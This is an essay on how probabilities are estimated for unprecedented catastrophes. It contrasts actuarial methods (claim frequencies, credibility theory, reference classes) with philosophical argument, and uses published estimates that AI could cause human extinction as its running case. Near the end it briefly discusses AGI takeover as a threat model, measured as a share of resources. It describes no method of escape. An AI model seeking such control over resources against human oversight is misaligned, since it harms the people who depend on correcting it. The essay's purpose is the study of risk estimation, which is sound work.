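# Estimating the Probability of Unprecedented Catastrophes: Actuarial Methods and Philosophical Argument

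## What a probability for an unprecedented event can mean

People who plan for disasters sometimes need a probability for an event that has never happened, such as a pandemic worse than any on record or human extinction. Actuaries estimate insurance risks from records of past losses. Philosophers, and many researchers who write about human extinction, reason from general premises about the world. Can such reasoning produce a useful probability, or does that require data and statistics? In September 2026, an estimate about artificial intelligence drew wide public attention to this question.

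On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reported the exchange and wrote that such warnings were impossible to validate. Within a week Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and that the 10% came only from subjective belief and not from data, a model or observation.

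In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) recalls that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, tests forecasts by tying them to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. This works badly for Hubinger's figure. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to score the forecast. If everyone is alive in 2036, Hubinger can fairly reply that he gave that outcome a chance of up to 90%. So the figure needs another kind of scrutiny, which should begin with exactly what it is a probability of.

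### Event, severity, time span, condition

"AI kills all humans" doesn't specify the cause. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes two routes that worry experts: people use a powerful AI as a weapon, or people lose control of it. A forecaster who counts only loss of control will give a lower probability than one who also counts a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, even if they agree about everything else.

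Confusion also arises because people use the same term for outcomes of different severity. Scribner describes p(doom) as the informal name for someone's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and notes that some people take "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. An estimate can change greatly with the wording. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, giving 10% for AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere more than 50% for "the existential threat". The two figures need not conflict, because the larger one has no deadline and may cover outcomes short of extinction.

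Estimates for different events can be compared once the severity of each is clear. Harford reports that AI forecasters in a project called AIRO put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%. The death of everyone includes the death of a billion, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must put the chance of a billion deaths above 10% by 2036, and at least as high by 2050. The two estimates therefore conflict, and different definitions of "doom" can't explain the gap.

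*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but then restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If we assume for simplicity that the risk is the same every year, the shorter time span more than doubles the implied annual risk. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, or 4.4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, or 22% over the decade.

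Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is absent from the post as VandeHei and Allen quote it. This changes the claim in the other direction, because a 10% risk in a world without safeguards is a smaller overall risk than 10% in whatever world actually arrives. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, sets Hubinger's figure beside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, provided there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Turning Williams's number into an overall risk requires estimating how likely that condition is to hold and how high the risk is if it doesn't. Someone who accepts his 70%, but puts the chance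 of no regulation or slowdown at 40% and the risk otherwise at 5%, gets an overall risk of 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.31, or 31%.

Where a forecaster names no condition, a common default is "business as usual". Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, take it to mean that people go on reducing a risk about as much as they did when someone assessed it. They suspect that this usually overstates the danger, since it ignores future improvements in technology and government. (A frightening estimate can also provoke the very precautions that make it come out too high.)

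### Frequency, model output and credence

Even a fully specified figure can report three quite different things.

A probability can be a **frequency**, the share of cases in a defined group in which an event occurred. If 30 of 1,000 insured houses had a fire last year, the frequency is 3%, which anyone can check by recounting. Applying that 3% to another house requires a reason to think it belongs with the others. Human extinction has no such frequency. Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that it has never happened, and that even relating it to events that have happened, such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear near misses, requires some subjective estimation.

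A probability can also be the output of a trusted model, meaning a set of assumptions from which the number can be calculated. Two fair dice have a 1/36 probability of showing a double six even if nobody has ever thrown them. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate by Barrett and colleagues that the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is, with 90% confidence, between 0.001% and 7%, a 7,000-fold range. Such calculations are valid within their models, but how much they tell anyone about the world depends on how far that person trusts the assumptions, and people trust assumptions about dice much more than assumptions about missile crews.

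The number can also be a **credence**, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed between 0 and 1. One traditional way to define a credence is through betting. A person with a credence of 10% regards 10 dollars as a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the event occurs. This approach also fails for extinction, because no one would be left to collect. Beard and colleagues mention that the forecasting site Metaculus had to ask users to answer its question on human extinction "in good faith" because it could never reward them for correctly predicting extinction.

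Hubinger wrote "I personally think", so his figure is a credence. Gold is right about where it came from, and he accepts that credences can help people compare and revise their beliefs. But he objects that when a specialist says "10%", the public takes it for a measurement. Hinton would probably agree, since in Scribner's account he calls all such estimates, including his own, wild guesses.

### Bayes' rule and coherent error

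Credences do answer to some rules. They must be coherent, which means that they obey the laws of probability. Credence in a claim and in its denial must add up to 1, for example, and nobody may think it likelier that AI kills everyone than that AI kills at least a billion people. When new evidence comes in, Bayes' rule fixes how a credence should change:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior, the probability assigned to the hypothesis before considering the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it whether or not the hypothesis is true.

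Take someone who wavers between two views. On the high-risk view, the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade is 10%. On the low-risk view it is 0.1%. She gives each view a prior of 50%. Ten years pass and humanity is still there. The high-risk view gave that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the low-risk view 0.999, so her new credence in the high-risk view is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 0.474.

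After a decade of waiting, her probability for the high-risk view has fallen from 50% to 47%. A friend who began at 99% is now at 98.9%, and another who began at 1% is now at 0.9%. All three have followed the rule perfectly, but the two friends are about as far apart as before, so at least one of them is badly wrong.

An insurer might face the same two numbers as possible yearly claim rates for a new kind of policy. If a hundred separate policies run for a year without a claim, even an insurer that began 99% sure of the 10% rate should end up only about 0.3% sure of it. With that much evidence, the prior hardly matters. Evidence about extinction is thin, so Beard and colleagues warn that priors carry disproportionate weight there.

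Coherence is a weak requirement. A man who is convinced that a fair coin lands heads 99% of the time can assign 1% to tails and 98.01% to two heads in a row, and his beliefs will be consistent. They are still wrong about the coin, as he would find out after a few tosses. Credences about extinction can't be checked by repeated trials in this way. Beard and colleagues hold that a person who states a subjective probability should also set out the reasons for it, so that others can challenge them.

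### Two ways of being corrected

From here on, the **actuarial method** means estimating a risk by a fixed statistical rule from recorded events and exposure, and correcting the estimate as new outcomes arrive. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for the event to occur. Insurers often count it in policy-years, where one policy-year is one policy in force for one year. Forty claims in 2,000 policy-years give a rate of 2% a year. If the next 2,000 policy-years bring eighty claims, the rate for the whole record rises to 3% without anyone having to argue for the change.

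A **conceptual argument** is reasoning from definitions, principles, thought experiments and plausible premises, without a record of outcomes. This is what "philosophical method" means here, and many people who use it are not philosophers. Hubinger's post contains part of such an argument when he adds that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Danger might follow from that premise, but the argument would need several more premises to conclude that extinction would follow, let alone to give it a probability of 10%.

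People correct such an argument by raising objections to it. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes the layers of argument that a newcomer meets. The bottom layer holds the arguments that occur to everybody, the next holds the standard rejoinders, the one above holds the rejoinders to those, and so on. In January 2025, his main reason for being calm was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. Reading the replies, without any event to refute him, was enough for him to place his arguments of that period in the bottom layer, among those that make people who have studied the matter roll their eyes.

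Objections can correct a philosophical argument substantially, because one good objection can refute a premise and undermine everything that rests on it. It is much less clear how an objection would move a figure from 10% to 7%. Beard and colleagues gave their lowest mark on three of their four criteria to purely analytical arguments, the most famous of which is the doomsday argument, though they allowed that such arguments can help people choose a prior. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that governments should not base policy on figures of this kind at all.

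### Where published figures come from

Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard, including asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They use "existential hazard" broadly, to cover human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and major catastrophes associated with either. They sorted the methods behind the claims, along with some that researchers could use but had not, into ten groups and marked each on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence available. Uncertainty is how well it handles and reports what nobody knows. Accessibility is whether a small research group could carry it out, and utility is whether the results help with policy and communication. Every method scored Low or worse on at least one criterion. Beard and colleagues explain their marks, but these are also opinions, based on informal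 judgement.

Of the 66 sources Beard and colleagues counted as of 2020, 45% relied at least partly on the subjective opinion of the author or other people, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI. Beard and colleagues did not think this disgraceful, because many sciences use expert opinion where other methods fail. They were more critical of how people used it. Few of those who gave subjective probabilities had trained themselves in calibration, which means matching stated probabilities to how often events given those probabilities occur, although a few hours of practice improves most people's calibration.

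Some of the figures were never meant as careful predictions. The economist Nicholas Stern needed a chance of human extinction to set a discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave his figure as part of a warning. Rowe and Beard distinguish the purposes a probability can serve. An insurer needs an accurate probability. A government choosing between two dangers may only need to know which is more likely, and groups trying to work together may need only an upper or lower bound they can all accept. Problems arise when someone uses a number produced for one of these purposes for another.

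Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published a reply in the same year and summarised it in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He noticed that the methods with good marks for rigour, uncertainty and utility had bad marks for accessibility, and the other way round; good estimates are simply more work. His main objection concerned severity. Beard and colleagues had chosen to examine only how people estimate the probability of a threat, and to leave aside how bad it would be, while warning readers that many of the claims left severity vague. Baum answered that the two cannot come apart. An existential catastrophe is by definition an event that passes some threshold of harm, so for any one kind of event

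P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(harm passes the threshold | event).

Suppose the chance of a nuclear war this century is 20%, and the chance that such a war would end civilisation is 5%. The existential risk from nuclear war is then 1%, but a researcher who studies only the outbreak of wars would estimate just the 20%. According to Baum, most of the surveyed studies estimate only the probability of the initial catastrophe, so they don't measure existential risk, which Beard and colleagues set out to discuss. The chance that a catastrophe would end civilisation also depends on whether harvests fail, whether governments hold together, and whether a second disaster strikes while people are still recovering from the first.

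## Estimating a risk from records of past losses

Baum's formula separates the chance of an event from the harm it does. Motor insurers split their risks in the same way, but they can measure both parts from past claims. Their estimates are about as well supported as any probability of future harm, so they are a good standard for judging weaker estimates.

### From claims to a price

An actuary begins by choosing a unit of exposure. For cars this is usually the car-year, so a policy that covers three cars for six months counts as 1.5 car-years. McClenahan (2001), in *Ratemaking*, notes that every unit is a compromise, since a 1999 Rolls Royce and a 1989 Chevrolet each count as one car-year. A good unit varies with the risk and is practical to measure. Insurers price cover for workplace injuries by payroll rather than number of employees because the benefits depend on wages. For product liability,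 the best unit might be the number of products in use, but usually nobody knows that number. Once insurers choose a unit, they rarely change it, because a change could make their old records useless.

Suppose 10,000 drivers each hold a policy for a full year and make a total of 500 claims, at a mean cost of 4,000 dollars per claim. Actuaries call this mean cost the severity.

frequency = 500 / 10,000 = 5% a year

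pure premium = frequency × severity = 0.05 × 4,000 = 200 dollars

The **pure premium** is the average loss per unit of exposure. (A driver can claim twice in a year, so the 5% is strictly a number of claims per driver and not a share of drivers, but at this level the difference is small.)

An insurer that charged 200 dollars would have nothing left for staff, commission or a bad year. McClenahan gives a formula for the full price:

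price = (pure premium + fixed expenses) / (1 − variable expenses − profit and contingencies)

If fixed expenses are 40 dollars a driver, commission and similar costs take 15% of the price, and the insurer wants 5% for profit and contingencies, the price is (200 + 40) / (1 − 0.15 − 0.05) = 300 dollars. The allowance for profit and contingencies includes a margin in case claims turn out worse than expected. This margin raises the price but doesn't change the estimated claim frequency, which is also 5%. People who publish probabilities of catastrophe don't always separate caution from the estimate in this way, and a probability rounded up to be safe is no longer an estimate of the risk.

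### How much the record can be trusted

Even if the true rate stays at 5%, the number of claims will vary from year to year by chance. Actuaries often describe this variation with a Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. Its standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the expected number of claims, or about 22.4 when 500 are expected. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, calculate that an insurer expecting 500 claims has a 97.5% chance of seeing between 450 and 550. Conversely, if an insurer records 500 claims among 10,000 drivers, the estimated frequency is 5%, give or take about 0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

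The pure premium is less certain than the frequency, because claims differ in size and one bad crash can cost as much as fifty dented doors. Suppose the standard deviation of a single claim is 8,000 dollars, twice the mean. If the size of claims doesn't depend on their number, the standard deviation of the year's total is

√(500 × (4,000² + 8,000²)) = 200,000 dollars,

which is 10% of the 2 million paid out. So the pure premium is 200 dollars with a standard deviation of 20, and the true value could easily be 170 or 230.

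More data would help, because the average of many independent cases from the same process gets closer to the true mean as the number of cases grows (the **law of large numbers**). But the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so an insurer needs a hundred times as many drivers to cut the error to a tenth. Rare events make this harder because accuracy depends on the number of claims, not the number of policies. In Mahler and Dean's table, an insurer that expects 100 claims has a 68% chance of seeing a total within 10% of that number. An insurer that expects ten claims has a 25% chance, however many policies it has sold.

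Actuaries commonly treat a record as fully reliable for estimating claim frequency once it contains 1,082 claims, which gives a 90% chance that the estimated frequency is within 5% of the true value. Mahler and Dean acknowledge that the 90% and the 5% are somewhat arbitrary. For the pure premium, with claims as variable as those above, the same standard requires 5,410 claims, or about 108,000 driver-years. Actuaries often reduce this requirement by capping large claims. If the cap lowers the standard deviation of a claim from twice the mean to the mean itself, 2,164 claims are enough. The capped record is more reliable because it excludes losses above the cap, but the actuary must price those losses separately, and they are the ones that people who plan for catastrophes care about.

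An actuary can check the estimate against the following year's claims. Suppose the same 10,000 drivers make 560 claims, 60 more than before. Chance alone would produce a gap of 60 or more between the two years about one time in fifteen, so the increase isn't strong evidence that the roads have become more dangerous. The increase is 2.7 standard deviations if the original 500 is treated as the true expected number, but that count was partly luck too, and the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 33. The actuary might reasonably pool the two years, which gives 1,060 claims in 20,000 driver-years, a frequency of 5.3% and, if severity hasn't changed, a pure premium of 212 dollars. The actuary can then check that figure against the third year's claims. McClenahan warns readers not to mistake the precision of a printed rate for accuracy, which can be judged only in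 "the cold light of actual loss experience".

### Borrowing from a wider group

A small group has too few claims for its own record to be a reliable guide to its risk. For example, a firm with 60 delivery vans that made 12 claims in two years has a claim rate of 10% a year, while the rate for delivery firms in general is 5%. If the insurer bases the premium on 10%, it may overcharge the firm because of bad luck, but if it uses 5%, it ignores the only evidence it has about this particular firm.

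**Credibility theory** is the actuaries' method for choosing a figure in between. Whitney's *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918) set out the reasoning behind a plan that a national committee on workers' compensation insurance in the United States had recently approved. According to Venter's *Credibility* (1987), classical statistics had until recently used only directly relevant observations to estimate a quantity, while actuaries had been using related information as well since the early 1900s, sometimes in a fairly ad hoc way. Many drivers know the general idea from their premiums. Buhlmann's *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1966) gives the example of the 1963 Swiss car tariff, under which the worst grades of driver paid 280% of the basic premium and some of the better ones paid 60%.

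The blended estimate is

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × wider rate, where Z = n / (n + k).

Z is the credibility of the group's own record, n is the number of years in that record, and k compares two kinds of variation. One is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that chance produces in a single group's yearly result. The other is the variance between the true rates of different groups. Dividing the former by the latter gives k. For 60 vans and a true rate of 5%, luck alone moves the yearly rate with a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points. If the true rates of delivery firms differ with a standard deviation of about 1 point, k is roughly 8. The firm has a record of two years, so

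Z = 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2

estimate = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%.

k can be thought of as the number of years of an average firm's record that are added to the firm's own. Here k is eight years, which for 60 vans comes to 24 claims in 480 van-years. Adding the firm's own 12 claims in 120 van-years makes 36 claims in 600, the same 6% as before. The added years matter less as the firm's own record grows. If that record reaches eight years with the rate still at 10%, the estimate rises to 7.5%.

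*Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an online actuarial textbook by openacttexts, shows that for some common models, including the one behind the van example, the credibility formula gives exactly the same answer as Bayes' rule, with the wider rate as the prior. So actuaries use priors too, but theirs are frequencies from other firms' records, which a sceptic can check by recounting.

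The value of k is often uncertain, and actuaries sometimes pick it by judgement. Mahler (1986) found in *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* that errors in k have relatively little effect on the results. In the van example, halving k to 4 raises the estimate from 6% to 6.7%, and doubling it to 16 lowers the estimate to 5.6%.

A delivery firm that opens tomorrow has no record, so n = 0, Z = 0 and the estimate is 5%, which comes entirely from other firms. The value of k no longer matters, and the estimate depends only on which wider group the actuary chooses. It would be 3% if the actuary used the rate for commercial vehicles of every kind, or 12% using the rate for motorcycle couriers. The formula works with any of these groups and doesn't help the actuary choose among them. For a van firm, a sensible choice is fairly obvious, and within a few years the firm's own claims will start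 to correct a poor one. A wholly new kind of catastrophe also has no record, but people want a sound estimate of its risk before any losses occur.

### When the procedure works

The 5% estimate is trustworthy because many drivers are similar enough to compare, one driver's crash usually has little to do with another's, and next year's roads will be much like this year's. Claims also come in soon enough for insurers to notice a bad estimate before it does much damage. Any of these conditions can fail, even in ordinary insurance.

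Similarity matters even when the average rate is correct. Suppose that half of the 10,000 drivers have a true rate of 2% and the other half 8%. The average is still 5%, and the pure premium of 200 dollars covers the claims. Then a rival learns to tell the two kinds apart and offers the safe drivers a pure premium of 80 dollars. When they leave, the insurer loses 120 dollars on each remaining driver, who costs 320 dollars, because the 5% rate was correct only for the original group. McClenahan calls this adverse selection.

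A lack of independence between losses does more harm, and it may not show in the records. Suppose 10,000 houses each have a 5% chance of flooding in any year. If they are scattered across a continent and flood independently, the insurer can expect about 500 floods a year, with a standard deviation of around 22. If they all stand on one flood plain and flood together, the long-run average is still 500 a year, but most years have no floods and about one in twenty has 10,000, so the standard deviation is nearly 2,200. After ten years the insurer has records of 100,000 house-years but only ten independent observations, and there is a 60% chance that they include no floods. A danger that threatens everyone at once is an extreme case, because each year gives only one observation of whether humanity survives, however many people are alive.

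Actuaries can adjust for change, as long as it is of a familiar kind. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016) lists adjustments for extraordinary events, changes in benefits and rising costs. If repair costs grow by 6% a year and the new policies start two years after the recorded claims, the actuary raises the mean claim from 4,000 to 4,494 dollars and the pure premium from 200 to about 225. This works because the actuary can estimate the 6% from records of repair costs. For a change without precedent, such as the arrival of a new kind of vehicle, the actuary has no trend to extend. The credibility formula has the same weakness, since it assumes that a policyholder's exposure to loss stays the same over time.

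Feedback can also be slow. Injured people may report a claim years after an accident, and McClenahan notes that the recorded losses for a given year therefore tend to grow over time. An insurer that treats its first-year figures as final will set its prices too low, and may keep doing so until the late claims arrive. In doctors' malpractice insurance, the delay caused enough trouble that insurers changed the contract. Traditional policies covered injuries that occurred during the year, whenever the patient claimed, while newer "claims-made" policies cover claims made during the year. Werner and Modlin explain that this change shortens the period the actuary has to forecast and so makes the price less risky. Most forecasters, including those estimating the risk of extinction, can't solve their problem by redefining the event.

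### Formulas against experts

For about a century, psychologists have tested whether an experienced person who looks closely at each case predicts better than a rule. They compare statistical prediction, in which a formula or table turns the facts of a case into a forecast, with clinical prediction, in which a person considers the facts and forms a judgement. The term "clinical" comes from the early studies of patients, but it also covers judgements by parole boards and admissions committees.

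*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison of formal and informal prediction back to a 1928 study of 3,000 prisoners on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

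In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing the two methods. The statistical method did at least as well in all of them, if one corrects a study that Meehl had mistakenly scored as a win for the clinicians. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reached the same conclusion from nearly a hundred comparisons. They wrote that a fair comparison gives both sides the same facts and tests the formula on new cases, because a formula can by chance fit the cases used to build it.

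Grove and four colleagues published the largest of these reviews in full in 2000. It is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. They looked for English-language research since the 1920s on predictions about health or human behaviour and found 136 studies with 617 comparisons. They counted one method as more accurate only if its lead was at least equivalent to being right 60% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time. The formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64.

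Nearly half of the studies were ties, so the result is weaker than people sometimes suggest. But in most of the studies the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, and they still rarely predicted better. Grove and Meehl could find nothing that the eight exceptions had in common, and a clinician's experience made little or no difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) combined 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners and also found the statistical methods somewhat more accurate. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts would sometimes do better to hand their cases over to a formula simple enough for a clever eight-year-old, though they add that finding the formula takes some expertise.

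The studies don't show that statistical rules are better than expert opinion for unprecedented catastrophes. Grove and his colleagues included a study only if it reported what actually happened to the people concerned, so none of the 136 could have compared predictions of an event with no recorded outcomes. Grove and Meehl also consider the practitioner who objects that no formula exists for the case at hand. They answer that if this is true, the debate is irrelevant, because "one cannot use something one does not have".

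A reasonable reply is that some of the winning formulas were not fitted statistically. Burgess gave each of his 21 facts the same weight. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, Wittman chose 30 variables and weighted them by judgement. The resulting scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. So perhaps a panel could list warning signs for a new kind of catastrophe and score them by a fixed rule.

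Such a list might well make the experts more consistent. But Wittman weighted each variable by the importance it had been given in earlier studies, which had recorded whether patients recovered. The score also has to be converted into a probability. A parole board does this for a prisoner with 15 favourable facts out of 21 by looking up how often earlier prisoners with that score kept out of trouble. A panel could give the coming century a score of 15 out of 21, but it would have no earlier centuries with that score and a known outcome to look up, so whether to read the score as 1% or 30% would still be a matter of opinion.

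An event can have a probability even if it can happen only once. Some critics would say that statistics can't apply to extinction for that reason, and Grove and Meehl answer the same complaint from clinicians who regard each patient as unique. They imagine a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette with one of two six-chamber revolvers, the first holding one bullet and the second five. The prisoner's choice matters even though he will play only once. He can work out his chances because he knows how many chambers are loaded. A surgeon's patient can instead ask how many earlier patients survived the operation. Grove and Meehl accept that this leaves a real difficulty, because the patient belongs to several groups at once and the survival rate depends on which group the surgeon uses.

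## Choosing the reference class

A surgeon's patients might have a survival rate of 95% overall, 90% if they are over seventy and 80% if they have a weak heart. The group of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate the probability of a new one is the **reference class**, and the frequency in that group, before considering anything else about the new case, is the **base rate**. For an event that has never happened, it isn't obvious which past cases to count.

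### One case in many classes

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). In his example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis, and a doctor must decide whether to send John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, to live there. The first figure suggests that Madeira would harm him, and the second suggests that it would help him. Both figures are correct, so more data about the English or about people with tuberculosis would not settle which figure the doctor should use.

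In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, and this is still the standard advice. If 200 English people with tuberculosis have lived in Madeira and 120 of them improved, Smith's doctor can use 60% and ignore the two conflicting figures.

This works only if the narrow class has enough people in it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of a life insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No one else is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her in age, weight or medical history. Each way of widening the class can give a different death rate. Credibility weighting offers a compromise when one class lies inside another, as a van firm lies inside the delivery trade, but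 it doesn't settle what to do when two classes merely overlap.

Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten of them pay. Ten of the crowd are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if the class is the whole crowd, 10% if it is Boy Scouts and 33% if it is Canadians. (With exactly these counts Alfred is in the clear. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, one too many, unless somebody is both, and only Alfred is. If a dozen people had paid, the puzzle would stand.)

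Unprecedented events raise the same problem as Alfred's case. Superhuman AI has never arrived before, so a forecaster has to drop some feature of the event to find any past cases. She can count inventions, intelligent species, or dangers that people have feared would end humanity. Reichenbach's advice doesn't help her choose, because none of these classes lies inside another.

### Why credences don't escape

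Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability have the same problem as the frequency interpretation, unless they provide no guidance.

On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, but someone has to choose the cases. For a ball of unknown colour, the probability of red is 1/2 if the cases are "red" and "not red", and 1/3 if they are "red", "blue" and "green". On the logical interpretation, a probability is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence one includes. On the propensity interpretation, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. A coin toss has a propensity of about 1/2 to land heads, but the same toss, described by its exact force, height and spin, may have a propensity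 close to 1.

Someone who reports a credence of 70% that Smith will recover has not taken her number from any reference class. Hájek accepts that she avoids the problem if coherence is the only rule she recognises. But then 5% would have been just as acceptable, and her number gives Smith's doctor no reason to act. If she adds the rule that credences should follow known frequencies, she has to say which class's frequencies to use. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on Hájek to argue similarly that switching from propensities to credences does not solve the problem for individual cases.

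Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. The probability that Smith improves is 10% given that he is English, and 90% given that he has tuberculosis. These statements don't contradict each other, so there is no longer a puzzle about which probability is the "real" one. The practical puzzle remains, because Smith still has to decide whether to board the ship.

### When data can settle the choice

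The choice of reference class is less arbitrary than it looks for an insurer or a hospital, which makes thousands of predictions and can compare them with outcomes. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will return within twelve weeks. Both are right on average for men, for women and for every age group, but for 2,000 patients one model predicts an average probability of 10% and the other 30%. Those 2,000 patients are also a reference class. If 580 of them (29%) return, the hospital knows that the 10% model is wrong about them and can correct it.

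Roth and Tolbert show that repeating this step always brings the two models close together, and that each correction makes a model more accurate. In their illustration, about 34,000 records are enough for the models to agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases. They also state that the procedure can't settle an individual prediction, because it requires a large group of cases with known outcomes on which the models disagree.

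### A worked case: extinction by AI

The fullest attempt to apply reference classes to an unprecedented catastrophe comes from Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He wanted a prior for the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI more capable than people across the board, would cause human extinction. He calls the work rough and non-academic, and recommends it as a starting point that people should then adjust. Five of his classes bear on extinction. These are his figures for a period of fifty years:

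| Class | What he counted | Lowest | Weighted mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0 | 6.7% | 67% |
| Previous technologies | Extinctions caused by threatening inventions | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Product defects | Serious or fatal faults in cars, drugs and meat | 2 in 10 billion | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Existing AI systems | Recorded incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.07% | 0.5% |
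| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, bioweapons and others | about 0 | 0.005% | 0.056% |

(His summary has 0.104% as the highest figure for existing AI systems, but that is the ten-year value. Fifty years at the same annual rate gives about 0.5%.)

The means differ by a factor of more than 1,200. The range within a class can be even wider, and the species class shows why. About half of the species of megafauna (very large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived. That gives an estimate of 50% if the class of intelligent newcomers contains only humans. Freitas-Groff also considers the class of great apes, which has eight living species. As far as he knows, seven of them have driven nothing to extinction, so the average rate is 6.25%. For all 450 species of primate it is 0.11%. The extinction data are the same in all three calculations, but the estimate changes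 450-fold with the definition of an intelligent species.

He also had to convert the time scale. The megafauna died out over tens of thousands of years, but he wanted to estimate the risk in the first fifty years of AGI. If AGI changes the world no faster than a biological species does, the human figures fall to roughly zero. If the amount of computation matters instead, AGI might do as much in fifty years as humanity did in all its prehistory, and the figures stay the same. The fossil record can't show which possibility is right, and he gave weight to both.

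The other classes involve similar decisions. For previous technologies, Freitas-Groff listed inventions that might once have seemed capable of ending humanity. None did, so he used a standard formula for events that have never been recorded, in which the risk falls as the number of harmless cases rises. The formula gives 5% if the inventions are grouped into about nine broad categories and 0.6% if about 81 are counted individually. For product defects, the highest figure is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, and the lowest is an estimated chance of dying from recalled meat. For existing AI systems, he fitted curves to the small number of recorded deaths and extended them to 8 billion deaths. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and he warns readers to be very sceptical of the results.

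The entries for known threats are outputs of models. As he acknowledges, they aren't frequencies, since none of these threats has ever ended humanity. The highest comes from assuming that deaths from bioterrorism follow a power law, a curve on which extreme events are rare but not negligible. The lowest is a bound of 1 in 10⁶⁶⁰ on the yearly probability that the vacuum of space will collapse.

Freitas-Groff did a similar exercise for takeover, which he measured mostly as a share of resources. He looked, for example, at how much land people use and at the assets of governments and companies, which he treats as a kind of superhuman intelligence. The averages ranged from 16% to 26%. These figures aren't probabilities of disaster, because an AI could control a quarter of the economy on people's behalf.

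### What the weights do

Freitas-Groff combined the classes by starting with equal weights, reducing them for figures that largely duplicated one another, and making them unequal where he thought the intuitive case was strong enough. He gave most weight to the species class, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest.

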